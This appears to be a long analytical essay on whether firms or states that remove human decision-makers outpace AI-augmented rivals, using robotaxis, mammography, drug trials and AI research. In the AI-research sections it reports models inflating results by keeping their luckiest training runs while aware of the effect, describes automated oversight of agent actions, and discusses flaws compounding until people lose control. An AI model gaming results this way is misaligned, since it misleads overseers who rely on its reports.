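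Clinical trials might get shorter too. Amodei blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, since researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. They generally need only a quarter as many to detect an effect twice as large, so enrolment that takes 16 months would take about four if hospitals recruited at the same rate. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish could become normal for drugs that work very well.

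Running experiments in parallel also saves time, but the number of experiments grows quickly if each result determines which experiment comes next. Suppose each experiment has two possible results. To do two steps at once, a laboratory must run the first experiment and both possible follow-ups, three experiments instead of two. Four steps at once take 15 experiments instead of four, and ten take 1,023 instead of ten. Good predictions reduce the number, because the laboratory can skip follow-ups to unlikely results.

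None of this requires taking people out of the loop. A scientist can approve a better experiment, a drug with a larger effect or a thousand parallel tests. Replacing lab workers with robots is a separate choice from replacing the people who make decisions. Amodei notes that an AI could tell human staff which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. Robots are not yet ready to replace all of those staff. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Scientific American that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle some chemistry experiments, while work with animals is much harder to automate.

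But once better methods shorten the experiments, waiting for people to decide takes up a larger share of the total time. The table shows how long a search would take if the augmented team needed one day for each decision and the defector decided instantly.

| Search | Augmented team | Defector | Defector's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 rounds of 30-day tests | 372 days | 360 days | 1.03 times |
| 6 rounds of 30-day tests | 186 days | 180 days | 1.03 times |
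| 12 rounds of one-day tests | 24 days | 12 days | 2 times |
| 12 rounds of one-hour simulations | 12.5 days | 12 hours | 25 times |

Halving the number of rounds saves both sides about six months and leaves the defector's relative lead unchanged. Replacing the tests with simulations makes the defector 25 times as fast. If simulations could replace experiments on cells or materials, research would become more like software development, and an actor that insisted on human approval for every step would fall far behind.

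Simulations need checking, however. If the best design must pass one 30-day test in real cells, the augmented team finishes in 42.5 days and the defector in 30.5, so the defector is only 1.4 times as fast. If the team also lets its AI run all 12 simulations without asking for approval, and spends one day reviewing only the design that goes into the real test, it finishes in 31.5 days and the defector's lead falls to 3%.

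A laboratory like Capable's lies between these extremes. If its results arrive at five in the afternoon and a scientist chooses the next design at nine the following morning, each round takes 40 hours instead of 24. A rival that let its AI choose would be 1.7 times as fast. If the laboratory paid a scientist to work the night shift, and that person took an hour to decide, the rival would be only 4% faster.

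## What happens where permission and trust are required?

A company can take its own people out of the loop, but not anyone else's. Suppose its AI drafts a contract in a minute, and the customer's lawyers take two weeks to agree to it. A rival whose manager spends a day checking the same draft would sign only one day later. Regulators, judges and business partners make every company wait like this, however fast it decides.

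Some permissions also require a qualified person. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, explain that American rules against practising law without a licence may keep consumers from using AI for legal services. A firm that dismissed its lawyers could therefore lose the right to advise clients, while a rival with the same AI and one licensed lawyer could keep advising them.

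Faster lawyers may not win more cases either. According to Curl and colleagues, when American litigants' documents became digital, the parties used the mass of documents to burden their opponents rather than saving money. An autonomous firm that files ten times as many documents gains little once its opponent's AI can answer them all, and a judge still has to decide the case.

### Why useful technology can spread slowly

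Two of these researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), had already made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the technology itself improves quickly. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Better AI speeds up the invention but does much less to speed up the changes that follow.

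Their historical example is electricity, which barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The need for safety also slows development. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because their developers could expand each version to more roads only as far as safety allowed.

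Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that human slowness matters in most activities. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast steps and leave people in charge of the whole system. An augmented team does the same when it writes its rules in advance.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very rapidly, disagrees. Its essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts mostly make predictions about people with decades-old statistical methods. The essay replies that individual doctors did not wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and few rules stop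 an AI company from using its own models.

Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be so, but it does not make the essay's argument wrong.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many uses of AI in risky professions are mundane. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old for AI, but the restraints the guide lists still apply. Doctors who let a chatbot make their decisions risk a malpractice claim and may break their professional code.

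An autonomy defector is an aggressive adopter by definition, so the habits of cautious hospitals do not predict what it will do. But doctors who consult ChatGPT still make the decision themselves, so their example shows how fast augmented teams can spread, not how fast people will give up making decisions.

The two sides disagree less about what would settle the question. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless something, such as AI that improves itself, breaks the pattern.

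### What limits robotaxis now?

Robotaxis can still rely on people after a company removes the driver. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, runs the leading American service. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. They advise a car's software when it is uncertain what to do, but they do not drive the car, and the software can reject their advice.

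At those rates, each hour of a remote worker's time supports about 34 rides. If the hour costs $30, remote staff add about 90 cents to the cost of each ride. A driver on the same pay who completed two rides an hour would add $15. Waymo therefore already has most of the savings that autonomy can bring. If it dismissed the remote staff, cars that got stuck would stay stuck for longer. In California, the cars stopped for remote help about four times per hundred rides between July and September, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

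Waymo has grown quickly, but not as fast as a software company might, because its robotaxis have to be built and fitted with sensors even though it has no drivers to hire. It had roughly 4,000 cars by October, and reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It borrowed $5 billion in September to help pay for the expansion.

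Waymo also has to expand place by place. The Last Driver License Holder's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), a blog post, counts 15 American metropolitan areas and plans for a dozen more, as well as ten countries abroad. The fleet is unevenly spread. Der letzte Führerscheinneuling's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), which relays Bloomberg figures, puts more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, together about half of the total, and little more than 50 in Houston.

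California's experience suggests that a permit is necessary but does not bring in riders by itself. In mid-August the state's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion. The number of counties in its reports rose from five to 18, and the reported area more than tripled. Yet Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, only 13% more than in June. It is opening the new areas gradually, though it can move fast once it is ready. Within a week in October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas in California, Tennessee and Florida (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

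Waymo may also have had more cars in California than it could use, a problem that quicker decisions would not have solved. Between July and September, its cars drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. Nearly 48% of the miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that it may still have been recovering from its decision to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months.

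Many people want to ride in driverless cars. Tens of thousands signed up before Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California, rides in September were up 50% from a year earlier. But in a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, only 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in it, and about six in ten said they were afraid to.

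A driverless taxi service can grow for years by serving only the minority who are willing to ride. Its permits are more vulnerable to public opposition, because people who never ride can still vote or complain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that self-driving cars meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers. Waymo's collision rate in California fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters of comparable data, while complaints rose.

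Regulators can also reduce a company's savings from automation by requiring it to employ remote staff. According to the website Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but has since relaxed the rule. Under that rule, Waymo would have needed about 1,000 people on duty, rather than 70, for its 3,000 cars. In the United States, Senator Markey's office (2026) published an investigation in March into seven companies' use of remote staff. The investigation criticised the companies' secrecy and found that their safety practices varied widely.

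### Fewer readings, but the same authority

In breast screening, AI has reduced radiologists' work, but radiologists still make the decisions. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. In the trial reported in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Lund University, whose researchers took part in the trial, says the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

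The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to this method or the usual one. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although chance could explain that difference.

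With 44% less reading per woman, the same radiologists could screen about 79% more women. A clinic that let the AI decide alone would not need radiologists to read mammograms, but every woman would still need an appointment, an X-ray machine and someone to position her. If those cost £60 a visit and each reading costs £5, screening a woman costs £70 with the usual two readings, £65.60 with AI support and £60 with AI alone, excluding the price of the software. Moving from AI support to AI alone would therefore save about 9%.

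No group in the trial had an AI deciding alone, so it is unclear whether the doctors' remaining readings improve the results. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, concludes that a single reading with AI, which would leave one doctor to decide, may be a good alternative to two readings without it. If a later trial showed that the AI did better alone, a clinic would still need regulators and insurers to accept removing the doctor.

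In America, a company selling medical AI may have to persuade hospitals one by one. The law professor Glenn Cohen explains in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare* (2026) that hospitals mostly do their own checking, and that some can't afford it. Even if an AI can answer every hospital's questions at once, the company will still have to wait for each hospital's committee to decide.

### Will people deal with a firm that nobody answers for?

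Waymo's passengers let a machine drive them, and its business partners seem to accept this. Uber sends riders to Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, and lenders have trusted Waymo with billions of dollars. But Waymo has managers whom a passenger can sue or a senator can question. Its success shows that people will accept a machine's decision when a known company is responsible for it. A firm with nobody in charge would need more trust than that, because it would have no managers to hold responsible.

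The law often requires a person to hold a particular role in a company. A British company must have at least one human director, and American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it. A defector could meet both requirements by appointing someone who signs the forms and decides nothing. But that person may be taken to court if something goes wrong, so a sensible candidate would either ask for a lot of money or want to see the decisions first, which would put a human back in the loop.

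A firm cannot pass the blame to its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Customers sometimes avoid a machine even when it does the job well. In an experiment published in 2019 by Xueming Luo and colleagues, either a person or a chatbot phoned each of more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. The chatbot sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff when it did not disclose that it was a machine. Sales fell by about 80% when it told customers this at the start of the call.

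These were scripted sales calls, and people have since had years to get used to AI, so the loss today may be much smaller. The experiment also tested whether customers would talk to a machine, not whether they cared who ran the company. A defector could hire a person to make the calls and leave every decision to the AI. Large business customers are harder to satisfy this way because they are likely to ask who can authorise a refund or settle a dispute.

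### Which limits can an actor get round?

How firmly these limits hold depends on who imposes them, and on whether the actor is a company or a state.

| Limit | What a company can do | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own approval rules and customs | Ignore them | Ignore them |
| Licences and safety laws at home | Lobby for a change, or move the work abroad | Change the law |
| Laws where foreign customers live | Obey them or leave the market | Negotiate |
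| The consent of customers and partners | Earn it | Earn it, or use force within its own territory |

A defector can ignore its own paperwork, and in a field that nobody regulates it doesn't need permission, though it still needs users. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no authority over wellness apps or many of the systems that help doctors make decisions. A mental health chatbot can therefore reach millions of people without proof that it is safe.

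A company might also break a law and pay the fine. Suppose that each year this earns it £1 million and carries a one in ten chance of a £5 million fine. The expected fine is £500,000, so the company expects to profit by breaking the law. If the penalty is instead the loss of a licence worth £50 million, the expected loss is £5 million, and a company that cares only about money will obey the law.

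Companies can avoid some rules by moving work abroad. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearHealth, reports that the FDA says its slow procedures have helped push early drug research to China and Australia. The American government has responded by proposing a faster route for some early trials. But a company that tests its drug in Australia must still satisfy the FDA before selling it to Americans. Likewise, Waymo could move its programmers to another country, but it would still need permission to run its cars in San Francisco.

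A defector can also try to get the rules changed. The AI Futures Project expects that a superintelligent AI could influence officials to cut red tape. But an augmented team with the same AI could lobby just as well, and when a government relaxes a rule for one firm, it usually has to relax it for the others. The defector gains a lead only if the new rule allows decisions without people and its rivals choose to keep people involved.

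A state has much more freedom, because it writes the rules. It could license robotaxis nationwide without requiring remote staff, or let an AI approve drugs. But other states could copy the law within months if the results were good, and if they were bad, its own citizens would bear the harm while its rivals learned from the experiment. A government also cannot make foreigners trust a drug that no human regulator has examined, so it might have to keep the slower human review for exports.

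### When secrecy or force replaces trust

Luo's experiment shows why a defector might hide its use of AI. Suppose a firm sells £100,000 of services a month and pays £10,000 for staff to deal with customers. A defector that secretly uses AI instead saves £10,000 a month. If customers find out and its sales fall by 80% for a year, it will be £70,000 a month worse off than the firm with staff, or £840,000 over the year. Hiding the AI pays only if the chance of discovery in any month is below about 1.2%.

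The robotaxi company Cruise shows how badly secrecy can hurt a company. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were, while Waymo kept operating with much the same kind of permit. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise also had to recall its cars. The company later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. At the end of 2024, its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

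Secrecy suits activities that need nobody else's agreement, such as trading shares or spying. It suits a hospital or a bank much less, because inspectors and customers have a right to ask questions. A defector that stays hidden also finds it harder to borrow, advertise or sign long-term contracts, which it may need to do to grow.

A state can use force instead of asking permission. It can seize a hospital's records or order a factory to supply its army. This works best when the state needs something once and can easily check what it has received. Force works much less well for getting honest records every year, because patients who fear the state may stay away and doctors may leave things out. Inspectors can look for such gaps, but they cost money and take time. Foreign suppliers can also stop selling, and if a state gets an essential machine from a single company abroad, seizing every factory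 at home will not replace it.

However, autonomy could make it easier for a state to use force. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A state whose machines carry out arrests and seizures needs fewer people to obey, so it loses a restraint that its rivals still have. This gives an advantage to a ruler who wants to control a population, and it endangers the people who live there. The advantage over other states is smaller, because a state can force scientists to hand over existing results, but frightened scientists are unlikely to volunteer new ideas.

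## Can a lead in AI research turn a narrow advantage into a broad one?

A trading firm that gets faster earns more money, but its speed does not help it with anything else. An AI company that gets faster at research ends up with better AI, which it can use in trading, medicine, war and further AI research. A lead in AI research could therefore grow and spread to other fields. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have strong incentives to take humans out of the loop, because whoever automates AI research first could gain a decisive advantage.

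A defector can win this way only if each improvement speeds up the next one and people are what is slowing the research down.

### When progress speeds itself up

Suppose a laboratory spends 12 months finding a way to train equally good models with half the computing power. The better AI it can now build makes its research 1.5 times as productive. But the laboratory has used up the easiest ideas, so the next halving requires twice as much work and takes 16 months (12 × 2 / 1.5). The one after takes 21. If each improvement instead made research 2.5 times as productive, the next would take 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. Progress accelerates only if each improvement raises research productivity by more than it raises the difficulty of the next.

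Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call AI's acceleration of AI research self-sustaining if it continues without more people or chips. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score of general ability, and estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by about 9%. In their model, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and the next doubling takes about twice the work. At 9% per point, research becomes only about 1.5 times as productive, so on these figures the effect is too weak to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

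The 15% threshold is very uncertain. It assumes that the efficiency of training triples each year, but one estimate in the paper is tenfold. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, and today's 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If laboratories are putting in much more effort than the model assumes, each unit of effort is producing less, and the threshold is higher.

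An acceleration might also be short. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI cannot improve, even unlimited progress on the other half would only double efficiency.

AI progress seems to have sped up recently. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete by itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. AI's contribution to its own development may be causing the faster progress, but extra chips or people's ideas could also explain it.

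### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. If a laboratory's number of chips stays the same, better AI can produce more ideas than the laboratory can test.

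How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Taxis and drivers have a σ close to zero, because a second driver is no use when there is only one taxi. A common formula for research output, with equal weight on thinking T and computing power C, is

(½Tᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what the formula gives if thinking grows and computing power does not.

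| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 times the output | 1 times the output |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI laboratories with two economic models and got opposite answers. In the first, thinking easily replaces computing power. The second accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, and its σ is close to zero, which means thinking can hardly replace computing power at all. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large AI model. Neither estimate is secure, because Whitfill and Wu had limited data on computing and wages.

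The dispute matters most for very large increases in thinking. If a laboratory could think 1.25 times as fast by removing its human decision-makers, its output would rise by 11% with a σ of 0.5 and by 12% with a σ of 2. With a σ close to zero, its output would not rise.

Better algorithms let a laboratory train equally good models with less computing power, but it needs chips to test which algorithms are better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training became 1.5 times as efficient each year in small models and 2.5 times as efficient in the largest ones. If that is right, small experiments understate the benefit of some improvements, so a laboratory may need large ones too.

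### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, which has much the same effect as having more chips. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) gives this as a reason to measure "research taste", the skill of knowing what is worth trying.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of that skill in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 models eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model described each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

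Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months.

The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so they were not AI-augmented teams. A laboratory whose people stay in charge can let Opus 5.5 choose the experiments and get the same 2.3-fold gain. A defector that took people out of the loop would save only the time they spend approving experiments.

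The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had seen the score. None of the 540 AI solutions the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the experts' solutions. The test therefore gives no evidence that people would have been more inventive in the same 40 hours.

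Over longer periods, people have made deeper contributions. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, one human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, cite it as an example of a deep improvement. By the time they wrote, AI systems had also been credited with helping on four recent improvements in the contest.

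### Research with no score to aim at

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use for each question and extra money for chips. They read the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6 and rejected both.

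The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers kept telling them that their drafts were not good enough, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. With perhaps an hour's work, a person who looked in on the second day could have told them to go back and test the first idea properly.

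Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but newer models may do better.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a scored test by Epoch AI. Two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement.

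Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest scores, and their reasoning shows they knew the effect this would have. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully. A laboratory with nobody checking might build its next model on a method that does nothing. It could have a second AI check the first, or rerun every promising result, but the reruns would take up chip time.

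### What people still do at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's own research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work completely on its own.

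Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much the AI had contributed. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the estimate would be too high, but that alone would not explain such a steep rise.

People are already out of the loop for most of the agents' individual actions. In August, software checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and people read only the 50 or so most serious ones. If each took an hour, one or two people could read them all, so removing these reviewers would not make the research noticeably faster.

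The people who choose what to work on matter more. According to The Next Web, Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. If this trend continues, the case for keeping people in these decisions will weaken.

### What would dropping the last deciders gain?

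The gain depends on how much of the thinking and coding has to wait for people, and on how much AI progress as a whole would speed up if that work went faster. The second is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to go twice as fast. By its reading, a model from the AI Futures Project puts the figure at about eight times, and Anthropic's own estimate implies about 40 times.

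The table shows the range these three figures imply if every further doubling of staff speed raises progress by the same proportion, both laboratories have the same chips, and the AI makes decisions as well as the people it replaces.

| Share of thinking and coding time spent waiting for people | Anthropic's figure | AI Futures Project's figure | Redwood Research's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% faster progress | 8% | 10% |
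| 50% | 14% | 26% | 35% |
| 80% | 35% | 71% | 100% |

In a year, the defector gets about two weeks ahead at the low end, three months in the middle, and a full year at the high end.

A well-run augmented team is probably near the top row today, because its people can approve a week of experiments in advance and let the agents run overnight. As AI gets faster, the people will cause a larger share of the delay unless they approve more work at a time.

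The defector also loses whatever those people contributed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. The human-only share shrinks as AI becomes more capable, so a laboratory that dismisses people too early leaves essential tasks undone or does them badly.

Even small mistakes could cancel the gain. A defector whose progress is 4% faster loses its gain if it wastes 4% of its research on bad directions, and one whose progress is 26% faster loses it at 21%. Given the rejected papers and inflated results of 2026, a laboratory that removed its last human decision-makers now would probably fall behind. That could change within a year if models keep improving at their present rate.

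Mistakes in the AI's goals would be more serious. Anthropic has described a future in which AI builds its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's warning that rare flaws could then compound until people lose control. If that happened, the company might not be the one to benefit from its lead.

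One calculation seems to favour removing all humans from AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the model of Cunningham and colleagues and found that, in a fully automated laboratory, progress would keep accelerating on its own under most plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would happen under far fewer of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. In the model, better AI makes chips and AI researchers more productive, but not human staff.

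However, the laboratory can keep some people and still pass the threshold. Suppose it divides the budget it doesn't spend on people equally between experiments and AI researchers, and that the value of more capable AI researchers is in the middle of the estimated range. By the same formula, progress keeps accelerating as long as less than about 18% of spending goes to people. A laboratory could spend 5% on a small group that chooses the direction of research and still be well past the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn call their own calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend in their small experiments also holds for the largest models.

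### How long would the lead last?

The same lead gives a much larger advantage if progress is accelerating. The table shows how many improvements a defector and its rival have each finished after 45 months in the two examples from the start of this section, if the defector works 1.25 times as fast.

| Effect of each improvement on research | Rival | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as productive (progress slows down) | 2 | 3 |
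| 2.5 times as productive (progress speeds up) | 6 | 12 |

In the second case, the defector would in theory finish infinitely many improvements by month 48, but a shortage of chips or data, or the laws of physics, would stop the acceleration before then. Even if the acceleration lasted for only a few improvements, a lead of a few months could become very large, and how soon the rival caught up would matter a great deal.

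The rival can start by taking its own human decision-makers out of the loop. If the defector's progress is 26% faster and the rival follows after six months, the defector keeps a lead of about a month and a half. The rival may not realise for a while that it needs to follow. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose about automating their research.

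The rival can also learn the defector's methods when researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, or spies steal files. If every discovery reaches the rival within six months, the defector can never be more than six months ahead in what it knows. But using a method can be harder than knowing it. Newer models released while Epoch AI was finishing its test seemed to have memorised the human paper, yet even they could not fully match its result.

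More chips can also make up for a late start. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, a model three months behind the leader is half as efficient at choosing experiments. A rival with such a model could roughly keep up by running twice as many experiments, as long as it could run them in parallel and did not need each result before planning the next.

Money may matter more than removing people. By the AI Futures Project's figure, doubling the speed of the staff makes progress 26% faster. If computing power accounts for the rest of the effect, doubling the number of chips makes progress 59% faster. A defector that used a short lead to attract investors and buy more chips could stay ahead after its rivals had copied its rules. But investors worried about inflated results or unsupervised AI might prefer a rival.

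### Would better AI help with everything else?

A laboratory's AI can get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI improves most easily at work that a computer can score, such as making code run faster or proving theorems. It may improve much more slowly at work that is hard to score or has little data. AI research could then accelerate for years while most other activities changed little.

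If the AI's broad abilities do improve, the laboratory has to decide who may use them. Selling access brings in money for chips, but it also gives the better AI to the laboratory's rivals in every other industry. A drug company that buys the model can keep its own people in charge and still choose better molecules. If the laboratory keeps the model for itself, it has to enter those industries directly, and it will need factories, licences and trial patients like anyone else.

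A state might be able to keep its best AI model secret and still buy the chips it needs, because it could pay for them out of taxes. It could use the model first for work that needs nobody else's permission, such as finding flaws in a rival's computer networks or designing weapons. A lead of a few months in AI could be dangerous in those areas, especially if progress were accelerating. But the state could gain that lead by removing people from research decisions only if its AI chose research directions at least nearly as well as they did, and if its rival kept its own people in place for too long.

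## Would a whole economy run without human deciders outgrow the others?

A state could remove people from decisions throughout its economy, not just in its AI laboratories. Software would choose what each farm plants, which loans each bank makes and where each lorry goes. Rival states would use the same AI for the same work, but their farmers, bankers and managers would still make the final decisions.

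Faster decisions make a country much richer only if it has enough of everything else it needs to produce more. A restaurant with ten times as many cooks serves few extra meals if the same two waiters carry all the plates. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the whole American economy.

### What is unlimited output of one task worth?

In their model, every task is a potential weak link. Jones and Tonetti assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so no amount of cooking can make up for having no waiters. If the economy does an amount X of each task, its total output Y follows from

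Yᵖ = α₁X₁ᵖ + α₂X₂ᵖ + …, where p = (σ − 1)/σ

and each α is the weight of a task. In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of all costs. Because σ is below one, p is negative, and a task's term shrinks towards zero as its output grows. If tasks with a combined cost share s become unlimited, their terms disappear and 1 − s of the old sum remains. Taking the root gives

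new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, this is 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's law with costs in place of time. The table shows how many times as much the economy would produce.

| Cost share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

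Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would make the country at most a few per cent richer under any of these assumptions. The largest gains come at the end, since in every column going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by as much as going from 0% to 90%.

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, based on studies of how easily machines replace labour. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises a later article by Jones, in which replacing half of the economy's inputs with AI raises output by 19%. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

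Computers provide some evidence that σ is low. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it got cheaper. But those computers mostly followed instructions, and AI that can plan and learn may replace other inputs more easily.

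### Growth that speeds up slowly

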